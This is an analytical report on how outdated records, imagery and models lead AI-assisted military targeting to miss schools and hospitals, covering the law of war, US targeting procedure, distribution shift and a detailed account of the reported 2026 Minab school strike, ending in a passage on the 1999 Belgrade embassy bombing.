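# Recognising Schools and Hospitals in AI-Assisted Targeting When the Data Are Out of Date

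## How a protected site is recorded, recognised and missed

AI-assisted targeting uses machine-learning software to help military staff find, identify and rank possible targets. The data company Palantir built one such system, the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines images, signals and database entries on a single map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it.

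Targeting staff rely on satellite images taken on a particular day, database entries last edited in a particular year, and software trained on older photographs. Buildings may have changed use since then. An army gives up a barracks and a school moves in, or a clinic opens in a disused warehouse. If the data lag behind such a change, staff can follow procedure and still attack a building that the law of war forbids them to attack.

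### Schools, hospitals and how each loses protection

A protected object is a building or site that the law of war forbids attacking unless it loses its protection. Schools and hospitals both qualify, on different legal grounds.

A school has the general protection of civilian objects, which the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected Objects and Property* defines as all objects that are not military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. A school that meets the first condition nearly always does so through its use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation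 Methodology* (2015), a US instruction that a later edition has replaced, gives the example of a school that the enemy uses to store weapons. The school becomes a lawful target, but the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain.

Under the treaty, whether a building is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack. Housing troops in 2015 does not by itself make a building a military objective in 2026.

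Hospitals have a much older special protection. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) traces it to the Geneva Convention of 1864 and notes that the 1977 treaty extended it to civilian medical units in all circumstances. It covers military hospitals too, so belonging to an army does not in itself make a hospital a lawful target. The protection is also harder to lose than a school's general protection, which can lapse without a warning. It ends only if someone uses the hospital, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded.

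### The duty to verify and the rule on doubt

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I bears directly on the use of old data. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian as well as military. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a legal commentary from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, notes that Britain used the same wording in a statement on ratifying the treaty, and describes that reading as generally accepted.

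Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether a normally civilian building, such as a school, is being used to help the enemy's war effort must presume that it is not. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied this rule in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, which Case Matrix Network reproduces. The tribunal held that nobody may attack such a building when it is not reasonable to believe that it is in military use.

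The United States has never ratified the protocol and has treated the two rules differently. It accepts a duty to verify, but the standard in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual is "feasible precautions", while the usual reading of the treaty is "all feasible precautions". *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in an international law journal, records a complaint by two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Richard Durbin, that omitting "all" dangerously lowers the standard. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction included the word, so the omission may matter less among targeting staff than among lawyers.

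The first edition of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, in 2015, stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. The department argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and could encourage defenders to mix military and civilian sites. The United States entered the same objection as a formal reservation to NATO targeting doctrine. In July 2023 the department reversed its position. The department's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* says the revised manual describes a "legal duty to presume" that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, added in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that the manual gives the department's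 view and not necessarily that of the whole government.

The manual's new text gives commanders considerable discretion. They need an honest and genuine belief, not speculation, that the target is a military objective, but the manual sets no fixed standard of proof and allows an attack despite some doubt. The feasible precautions it lists as examples include checking a location against no-strike lists, looking at the target again with surveillance aircraft, and confirming during the attack that it is the right object. To address outdated data, staff can also review previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, and whenever new information warrants it, to see whether the enemy still uses the object for military purposes. The manual does not define a reasonable interval.

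Lawyers have argued over whether the American presumption is now stricter than the treaty's. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, whose view the Lieber Institute commentary largely shares, point out that the treaty rule applies only once doubt exists (for the United Kingdom, only once the doubt is substantial), while the American manual makes civilian status the starting point for everything. For outdated data the difference is probably small. An entry that reads "barracks" is available information that the building is a military objective. A commander who sees that entry and nothing against it has satisfied the American presumption and has no doubt that would trigger the treaty rule. Only the duty to verify then makes anyone check how old the entry is.

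### One building in the US process

The steps below follow a secondary school in a country covered by US war plans. They come mainly from the 2015 instruction and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out the general doctrine for choosing targets.

The school first appears as an entry in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the military's long-standing authoritative store of intelligence on foreign facilities. A target record states what a site is, where it is and why it might be attacked. It gives the site's function as a five-digit category code: 49610 covers grammar, secondary and high schools, and 43410 covers hospitals. The Defense Intelligence Agency supervises the producers of these codes, and its medical intelligence centre is responsible for the health codes.

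The no-strike list is a separate list of sites that forces may not attack. Staff at the regional command produce a first version by querying the database for certain codes. Schools and medical facilities fall into Category I, the more sensitive of two groups. If a school is still coded as a barracks, the query will not return it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require commands to compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever one of them changes. This catches a site that appears on both, but it cannot catch a wrong code, because the lists draw on the same database and share its errors.

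Corrections have to come from outside. Anyone with a stake in the process, including civilian agencies, can identify and nominate a site, and a command may list a site at risk before anyone has verified it. Staff must map a school on or beside a military base as a separate facility with its own code, and must assume that it serves a protected function unless they confirm otherwise, but this helps only if somebody has noticed the school.

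**Vetting.** If the building, still coded as a barracks, becomes a candidate target, staff assemble an electronic folder on it, and the intelligence agencies vet the folder to check whether the intelligence behind the proposal is accurate. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* names the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency among the bodies whose approval depends on this step. Before vetting, the folder needs at least minimal entries on possible collateral damage and on what intelligence an attack would gain or lose. Vetting is the step best placed to expose an outdated entry, provided the agencies look at the site afresh rather than only checking the folder against the database that supplied it.

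During **validation**, the staff check whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Military lawyers advise them but take the description of the building as given, so they can give sound legal advice about attacking a barracks when the building is actually a school.

**The estimate of civilian harm.** To estimate collateral damage, an analyst starts from the target and finds the protected objects within range of the weapon's effects. The analyst then considers whether another weapon or method would spare them and, where necessary, estimates casualties. When the Joint Chiefs revised the method in 2015, they reworded its first question to reflect that identifying the target is not primarily this analyst's responsibility. If a school has been mislabelled as a military site, the analyst therefore treats it as the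 target and looks for civilians in the surrounding area. The estimate omits the pupils because the staff take the school's occupants for soldiers.

Under the instruction, commands should at this stage use images no more than 90 days old, or up to 180 days old if the commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change in the protected objects nearby. A footnote adds that this limit sets no standard for refreshing the database, so the instruction allows a month-old image to accompany a ten-year-old entry.

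**Approval.** The joint force commander, or a delegate, approves the prioritised list of targets. These steps make up deliberate targeting, which deals with known sites on a schedule. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Staff then have far less time for each step, but they must still check every target against the no-strike list.

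### Where learned systems enter

Machine learning can enter this sequence at several points, and the tasks differ enough that evidence about one does not carry over to another.

Object detection finds and labels things in an image, such as vehicles or aircraft. In Maven, as CSIS describes it, computer-vision models mark potential targets in live satellite or drone feeds with a yellow box, and a human analyst can confirm or reject the label. Classifying a building's use is harder, since the model must infer from the outside what people do inside. Change detection compares images of one place from different dates to find what has changed, and would suit the periodic review of approved targets. The CSIS account describes neither building classification nor change detection, so it gives no reason to assume that Maven has a working school detector.

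Data fusion combines many sources in one view. The version of Maven at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Fusion saves analysts a lot of searching, but it also puts a live video feed and a decade-old database entry on the same map, where they may look equally current unless the display gives their dates. Language models can also answer questions about uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists intelligence summarisation among the uses of language models that the US military hosts on classified networks. If a summary leaves out when each fact was last checked, readers lose their best clue that the information is out of date.

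The CSIS paper maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but it gives figures only for speed and staffing, not for error rates. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. With so few people for so many targets, much depends on whether reviewers examine a label or accept it unchecked, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. The 2023 manual classes practices that reduce such biases as going beyond what the law requires. The Lieber Institute commentary disagrees, and its argument is stronger. If planners know that a bias leads to misidentification, and that training or deliberate challenge reduces it, using those remedies is part of taking feasible precautions.

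### Three kinds of lag

A miss is a protected site that the system or the reviewer fails to recognise as protected. A false alarm is an unprotected site that either of them flags as possibly protected.

Out-of-date data can cause a protected site to be missed in three ways. An outdated record is a target record that no longer matches how the site is used; public reporting suggests that the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, involved one. An outdated image shows the site before it changed but is given to an analyst or a model as if it were current. An outdated model is a classifier trained on data from before changes in how sites look or are used.

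In an invented case, a town turns an army depot into a school in 2023 and puts canopies over the yard for shade. In 2026 a foreign military considers the building as a target. If the record gives a use, its staff accept it. If the record reads "use unknown", they run a classifier on the latest image they have. To keep the components separate, each row of the table has only one that is out of date.

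| Out of date | Record | Image | Model | How the miss happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | "Depot", last edited in 2019 | Taken yesterday | Trained on this year's pictures | Staff accept the entry and never run the model |
| Image | "Use unknown", edited last month | Taken in 2022 | Trained on this year's pictures | The model labels the building a depot, which it was in 2022 |
| Model | "Use unknown", edited last month | Taken yesterday | Trained on pictures up to 2018 | The training pictures include no schoolyards with canopies, and the model labels these as vehicle shelters |

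Retraining, which means adjusting the model on newer labelled pictures, fixes only the miss in the last row. In the first row, the staff never consult the model, so improving it changes nothing. Somebody has to correct the record, or the procedure has to compare the record with the image. In the second row, the model already correctly labels the 2022 picture as a depot. A better model would give the same label with more confidence, so the staff need a new photograph.

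Even in the last row, retraining can fail if the new labels come from old records. If engineers take their labels from a target database that still lists forty buildings as depots when they are now schools, they will train the model to call such buildings depots. The model will then be as outdated as the database, despite its recent date.

### Distribution shift

The problem in the last row is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. If x is an image and y is the true use of the building in it, the training examples follow some joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each kind of image goes with each kind of use. The model's measured accuracy holds for data from that same distribution. If P(x, y) is different in the war zone, the accuracy figure no longer applies. The commander may get no warning of this,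 because classifiers can return a high score for an image unlike anything in their training data.

The distribution can shift in two ways that matter here. In the first, schools come to look different, as with the canopies. This changes P(x | school), the distribution of images of schools. A canopied school still looks different from a depot, so a model can learn to tell them apart with enough labelled examples.

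In the second case, a building's use changes but its appearance does not. For example, the army moves out of a plain two-storey block and a school moves in. This changes P(y | x), the chance that a building with this appearance is a school. A classifier's score depends only on the image, so identical images get the same score whatever the buildings are used for.

An invented example of this limit is a set of 100 buildings whose images are indistinguishable, of which 95 are barracks and 5 are schools. A model that labels them all barracks is 95 per cent accurate and misses every school. Even perfect retraining can teach it only that each building has a 5 per cent chance of being a school, so no threshold for flagging possible schools can separate them from the barracks. If the staff set the threshold above 5 per cent, the model misses all five schools. If they set it lower, the model flags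 all 100 buildings, including the 95 barracks.

To recognise a school that has moved into an old barracks, staff need information that a single picture does not contain, such as a list from the education ministry, a local contact, or a series of images from school mornings that shows children arriving. Change detection on the building itself can miss the school just as the classifier can, because if the building looks the same in both photographs, there is no difference to detect. The 180-day waiver for US imagery has a similar weakness, since one of its conditions is that intelligence shows no sign of change, and a school that has moved in may produce no such sign.

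## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force, and the US target record still classified it as a Guards facility. The attack is the most fully documented recent case of an outdated record leading to a strike on a school.

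The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), ordered an investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to carry it out. By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released the result, so most of the known detail comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg produced the two longest accounts, both carried by the Los Angeles Times: *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, from June, and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, from September. The New York Times, the Washington Post and CNN reported other parts. Some officials may have spoken to more than one outlet, so agreement between the outlets is weaker evidence than it looks.

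### The strike and the death toll

The attack came on a Saturday, a working day in Iran. Air strikes elsewhere in the country had begun at about 9.45 a.m., and at around 11 staff decided to close the school and started phoning parents. The strikes on Minab began at about 11.22, before many parents had arrived. Nine landed within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building hit.

The most detailed count comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who in early April put the dead at 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports at least 156 dead in its account of the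 UN inquiry. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The three extra children may be the pupils whom Iranian officials presume dead but whose remains searchers never found.

Earlier totals were higher. NPR's report of 12 March (Michigan Public, 2026) gave at least 165 civilians. CNN's early report, carried by KSL as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, gave 182. That matches the Iranian state media count of 168 children and 14 teachers, which Aydogan (2026) still cited in July in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. TVN24's *Nowe doniesienia o ataku na szkołę w Iranie*, a Polish summary of CNN's reporting, gave 175, and Bloomberg reported nearly 200 in June.

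The prosecutor counted fewer children than state media but almost twice as many teachers. His figure therefore seems to come from identifying the dead one by one, and it is the better one to use. All the counts probably come from Iranian authorities, since no outside organisation is known to have examined the bodies.

### What the site looked like, and who noticed

The change of use happened slowly and in plain view of satellites.

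| Date | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the naval compound | Satellite image (TVN24) |
| 2016 | A fence separates it from the compound | Satellite image (TVN24) |
| 2017 | Work on separate walls and entrances appears complete | Commercial satellite images (Los Angeles Times, September) |
| August 2017 | A football pitch and assembly areas are visible | Satellite image |
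| 2018 | The walls are brightly painted, and the ground has play markings | Satellite image (Los Angeles Times, September) |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database | People familiar with the investigation (Los Angeles Times, June) |
| After 2019 | Staff review the building several more times and leave the record as it was | People familiar with the investigation (Los Angeles Times, June) |
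| December 2025 | Dozens of people, probably children, stand in the schoolyard | Satellite image (TVN24) |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawks hit the school | Officials involved in the investigation (Los Angeles Times, September) |

According to the New York Times, targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. That would date it to about 2019, when the walls, entrances, pitch and paint were already in place. Images from then would have shown a school, or at least a building that no longer looked like part of a base, so their age alone cannot explain the miss. Either the officials were relying on even older images than reported, or they had a usable image and took the building's identity from the text of the record.

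CNN's sources offer some support for the second explanation. According to Aydogan, they told the network that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, including the data on the Guards site beside the school. Data that old would date from about the time the fence went up, or earlier. Both figures can be right if the written entry was older than the picture filed with it.

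The strikes of 28 February also damaged a medical clinic on the same compound. Its owners had walled it off between 2022 and 2023, so a picture from 2019 could not have shown the wall, and newer imagery might have made more difference for the clinic than for the school. The commander of the Guards had opened the clinic in January 2025, but that did not by itself remove its protection. The officials who described the Pentagon investigation to reporters talked about the school, and what American records showed about the clinic is not publicly known.

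The record of the whole compound may also have been out of date. Minab's mayor said the military had moved out about 15 years earlier, and the research group Forensic Architecture judged that any remaining operations there were probably administrative. US officials have continued to describe the neighbouring site as a Guards facility.

#### The remark of 2019

The analyst who noticed the changes was examining information about possible future targets in Iran. The analyst's remark was entered in a digital intelligence tool but did not reach the official database or any commander. People familiar with such tools told Bloomberg that at least two systems for recording remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the authoritative target database, and that the problem persists. Someone often has to enter corrections to that database, the MIDB, by hand.

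Accounts of what the analyst understood differ. Bloomberg's sources described remarks about changes or modifications. The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Nobody has published the analyst's wording. The difference matters because a note that the place was a school should have stopped anyone from nominating it as a target, while a note about a new wall would have given a later reader a reason to look again.

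The later reviews matter at least as much as the lost remark. Several times after 2019, staff examined the same building in peacetime, without a thousand other targets to finish, and left the database unchanged. Linking the two systems would have kept one analyst's observation from being lost, but it would not have made the later reviewers notice the same thing.

### From the record to a first-day target

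In the last days of February, Pentagon planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guards' navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff loaded the Minab site, still classed as a Guards facility, into Maven with other potential targets. People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the site was among the targets recommended for Day 1. They did not say whether the software ranked the site or officers using the software chose it.

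Either way, the wrong entry had more influence once it was inside Maven, which sits between the incoming intelligence and the later stages of review. A lawyer or commander at those stages would see a naval target that fitted the plan for the opening day, and would have no reason to doubt it unless they were also shown the entry's age.

The opening attack covered more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order for an assault of that scale shortened the time for finalising targets. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how well they fitted an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Maven speeds up assembling and matching information, but checking whether a building is still a barracks takes as long as before. A faster system can therefore easily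 give the checkers more targets than they can handle.

#### Warnings that commanders set aside

CNN reported in July, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence. According to TVN24's account of the same report, a senior officer had to approve adding a site to the target list. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. CNN's follow-up of 16 July, on the website of the television station KEYT, attributes their decision to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

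Analysts had been updating records, starting with mobile missile launchers, aircraft and other targets that threatened US forces. They left fixed sites for later, and the war began before they had finished. They had reason to put launchers first, because launchers can move at any time, but this order assumed that records of fixed sites would stay accurate for longer. The use of the Minab building had changed completely over the years.

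If much of the opening target data was over ten years old, the platform must have produced a great many of these age alerts, and the one on the Minab record would have looked like all the others. Commanders could see from it that nobody had checked the entry lately, but not that this entry, out of hundreds, described a school.

#### The reviews that remained

Vetting was the stage at which officials should have compared the record with the site. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes vetting as an "optional process" that a joint force commander may start once the target list exists. During vetting, officials examine any new imagery and any disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", and Centcom did vet targets before the operations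 against Iran. Two of the main questions the unreleased report could settle are whether that vetting covered the Minab record and whether anyone opened a recent picture of the site.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, describes a further check. Human reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can have computer-vision software compare satellite images of the site pixel by pixel for changes. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

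Under that arrangement, the software that could have exposed the outdated record runs only after a human becomes suspicious. A reviewer who sees the entry "naval facility" and an old picture of a naval facility has no reason to suspect an error. For fixed sites with old records, it would make more sense to run the comparison by default and have a human check any differences it finds.

Centcom's team of civilian-harm specialists, which had been cut to one person, did not review the site. Officials told Bloomberg that such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and that it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about Minab.

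### The dispute over AI's part

In the first weeks, many critics blamed artificial intelligence. A public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic had already drawn attention to the subject, as had reports that US forces had used Anthropic's language model Claude in capturing the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. On 18 March, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, instead blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. They said these people had failed to recognise changes in the images, and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database.

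Everything made public since about the record supports them. Human analysts created the entry, and human reviewers did not change it. The Washington Post, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried on 11 March, had likewise traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. No public account describes an image classifier labelling the school as military. The building already had a label, so the problem was an outdated record rather than an outdated model.

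Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a process run by people. He writes that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike, and Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. The argument is sound about what software could do if someone set it that task. But the military had AI-enabled software, and the Minab entry passed through it with the error uncorrected. His sources were also describing normal practice more than this particular target, and the formal investigation had barely begun when they spoke. Their accounts are good evidence of how target lists are made, but weaker evidence of what Centcom's staff did in February.

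Officials directly involved in the investigation attributed a larger role to AI when they spoke to Bloomberg in September. They told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, and that some had expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why these personnel expected this. The belief would have been dangerous even if Maven did everything its makers promised, because someone who thinks the software checks dates will take the lack of a warning to mean that the data are current.

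This account, in which staff waited for a warning that Maven was not built to give, is hard to reconcile with CNN's, in which commanders received warnings and overrode them. The two accounts may describe different people, if the alerts appear where analysts develop targets but not where operations staff view them in Maven. In that case, people developing the targets could see that the data were old, but operations staff could not. No public source has explained how the target-development platform and Maven exchange such alerts. An explanation would show whether the remedy is better software or stricter rules on overriding warnings.

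A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was to blame. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. Palantir's denial therefore addresses contractual responsibility, but not whether the product's design or the training given to users encouraged them to expect a check that did not exist until Palantir added one after the strike.

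There is less evidence about Claude. Albergotti reports that Maven takes in material from large language models such as Claude, which scan and summarise documents, and that these models are far from able to make targeting decisions. By this account, Claude was somewhere in the wider system during the war, but no public source establishes that it summarised the file on the school, helped to rank it or received any question about it.

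If Centcom had prepared its target lists by hand, the record would still have been wrong. The reviewers who overlooked the school after 2019 did so without any pressure from Maven. But without Maven, the staff could hardly have prepared so many targets so quickly, and a shorter list might have left time to open a December 2025 image that showed children in the yard. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that people made the error and that Maven helped move it through the final week too quickly for the remaining checks to work.

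#### The claim that the strike was deliberate

Some who condemned the attack believe the United States meant to hit a school. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Ali Bahreini, stressed that a precision missile had struck just when children were present, and rejected the term "collateral damage". An early investigation by Al Jazeera left open whether the attack relied on intelligence from before 2013 or was intended to shock Iranian society.

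The claim that the attack on the school was deliberate rests mainly on how accurate the missiles were and how obvious the school was. A Tomahawk flies to the coordinates its operators give it, so a precise hit could result from either a deliberate attack on the school or a wrong database entry. The UN investigators found that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile but does not establish what the planners thought the building was.

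On the public evidence, an error is much more likely than a deliberate attack on a school. A better argument for a deliberate attack is that the building was obviously a school, which makes it hard to believe that planners didn't know. But the building's history explains how they could have missed it, and US forces struck it within minutes of other buildings on the old compound, which suggests that planners were targeting the whole site. The account of an honest mistake does come from American officials, who have reason to prefer it, although they have also told reporters a good deal that embarrasses their own commanders.

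President Trump first blamed Iran, although the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

### The UN finding and the legal argument

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its conclusions on 17 September 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces struck the school, that the attack was indiscriminate and that it amounted to a war crime. It considered the school clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. UN inquiries of this kind usually apply the "reasonable grounds" standard, which is well below the proof beyond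 reasonable doubt that criminal courts require.

The mission concluded that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" that it was aiming at a military objective. It called the failure more than negligence. In its view, the United States directed the strikes at the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and was reckless about whether that would happen. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

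The mission also reported that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The anonymous accounts of the Pentagon's investigation describe a listed facility and do not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true, because a tip that an officer is at a "naval facility" sounds plausible to anyone who does not know that the facility is a school. If the mission is right, though, old data are only part of the explanation. A report of a person's location goes out of date within hours, and confirming it would have meant watching the building that morning, when pupils and teachers were there.

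#### Whether better verification was feasible

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued on 12 March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Details that emerged later strengthen that argument. The site had operated openly as a school for years, with a website and social media pages. The United States also chose the day the war began, so it was responsible for the hurry. "There's no fog of war on the first day," said Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who introduced a resolution to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

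The defence would start from the word "feasible", since what is feasible depends partly on the military circumstances at the time. Analysts had good reason to spend their time on launchers that could fire on US forces within the hour. Updating old records is also slow. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, US intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical information alone took more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times. Staff could not have completed a similar update for Iran in the last week of February.

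That is a good defence against the charge that the United States failed to refresh its whole database, but a poor one against the narrower charge that nobody made a quick check of each site. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check one fixed target against public maps and a recent satellite image, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or ten hours for 25 analysts. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and some schools leave no trace online. The Minab school did leave one, and the commanders had a list of alerts showing which records to check first.

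During an attack, the law also requires forces to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Forensic Architecture argued that Iranian media reports that a school had been hit, which began at 1.47 p.m., gave US forces a chance to reassess before further strikes on the area that afternoon. Reassessing could not have saved the people the first missile killed, and it is not known how soon the reports reached the officers in charge.

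Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified Additional Protocol I, so the duties to verify targets and take precautions bind them only as customary law. If the compound was still in military use, Iran may have breached its own duties by running a school beside it, which put the pupils in danger. Such a breach would not have released the United States from its duty to verify the target.

#### Negligence or recklessness

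A state can breach the law of war by failing to verify a target without anyone having committed a war crime. Most legal authorities require a guilty state of mind for a war crime, but they disagree about which states of mind qualify. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, and that negligence is not enough. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers read as excluding recklessness. The mission's wording matches the Galić approach, and a defence lawyer would challenge that first.

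The facts are also open to argument, because the size of the risk depends on whether one considers a single target or the whole list. In a hypothetical case, commanders approve 500 targets whose records carry an age alert, and one in every hundred of these sites has changed to civilian use since it was recorded. The risk for any single target is 1 per cent, which few people would call substantial. Across the list, about five strikes will hit civilian buildings, and the chance of at least one doing so is over 99 per cent if the errors are independent. A commander who overrides all the alerts at once can therefore sincerely believe that each target is probably sound and still be almost certain to approve a wrongful strike.

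The law assesses each attack separately, which favours the commander. But CNN's sources describe a general decision to go ahead despite the alerts, and it is reasonable to judge that decision by its overall consequences. The mission's finding of recklessness is most persuasive when judged this way, but it is weakened because nobody outside the government knows how many alerts there were or how often such records turned out to be wrong.

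#### Does a note in one database count as the commander's knowledge?

The 2019 remark, which should have cast doubt on the target, raises a separate problem. The American government held it in one of its own systems, but the people who approved the target had no link to that system.

The analyst's remark probably proves little about any individual's criminal responsibility. A court would ask what a particular officer knew, and by every account so far, nobody passed the remark to the commanders. The alerts are much stronger evidence, because they appeared in the platform where staff developed the targets, and senior officers reportedly decided to go ahead regardless.

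The state's responsibility is a separate question. The duty to verify covers everything feasible, and searching its own files is among the most feasible precautions a state can take. If a government could escape the duty by keeping its systems separate, it would benefit legally from its own disorganisation. The opposing argument is that a large intelligence service holds millions of notes, many of them trivial or mistaken, and that treating every one as known to the commander would demand more knowledge than any army has.

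The remark is best treated as evidence of what a reasonable search would have found, not as proof that any commander had read it, so its wording matters. If the analyst wrote that the building was a school, a search would have shown that it was one. If the remark recorded only a new wall, it would have justified a second look, and the United States would be answerable for not taking one. The mission attributed awareness of the risk to "the US" and not to a named officer. It is unclear from Reuters' account of the mission's findings whether that awareness came from the alerts, the remark or the general age of the data.

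### The report that the Pentagon has not released

Investigators submitted their findings in April, and officials have described the work as nearly complete for several months. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth had told Pentagon staff of plans to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, though the Pentagon had made no final decision on the timing. According to the article, carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike.

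A provision that Representative Sara Jacobs added to the House's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report on the strike within 30 days of its completion. The Senate's draft contains language with a similar aim, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in October. The Pentagon was still describing the investigation as ongoing, so the 30-day period in the House version could not yet start.

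## Two earlier strikes: the Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the Kunduz hospital in 2015

US forces had hit protected buildings by mistake before they used AI to help choose targets. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. US databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for half an hour. The no-strike list gave the hospital's correct position, but the crew had no copy, and the staff who could consult the list did not check the target against it until the gunship was already firing.

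### How the CIA located the wrong building

NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo. Its targets included the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that handled military purchasing. A B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the coordinates its crew had for the directorate. The bombs hit the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff.

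Two officials gave the main American account. Pickering presented it to the Chinese government in June 1999 as President Clinton's envoy (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, testified to a House committee in July (CIA, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

The CIA did not normally put together target proposals on its own. This was the only target it picked in the 11-week campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA’s One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). Its officers had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but they needed coordinates for the bombs. They consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997, but none showed the directorate.

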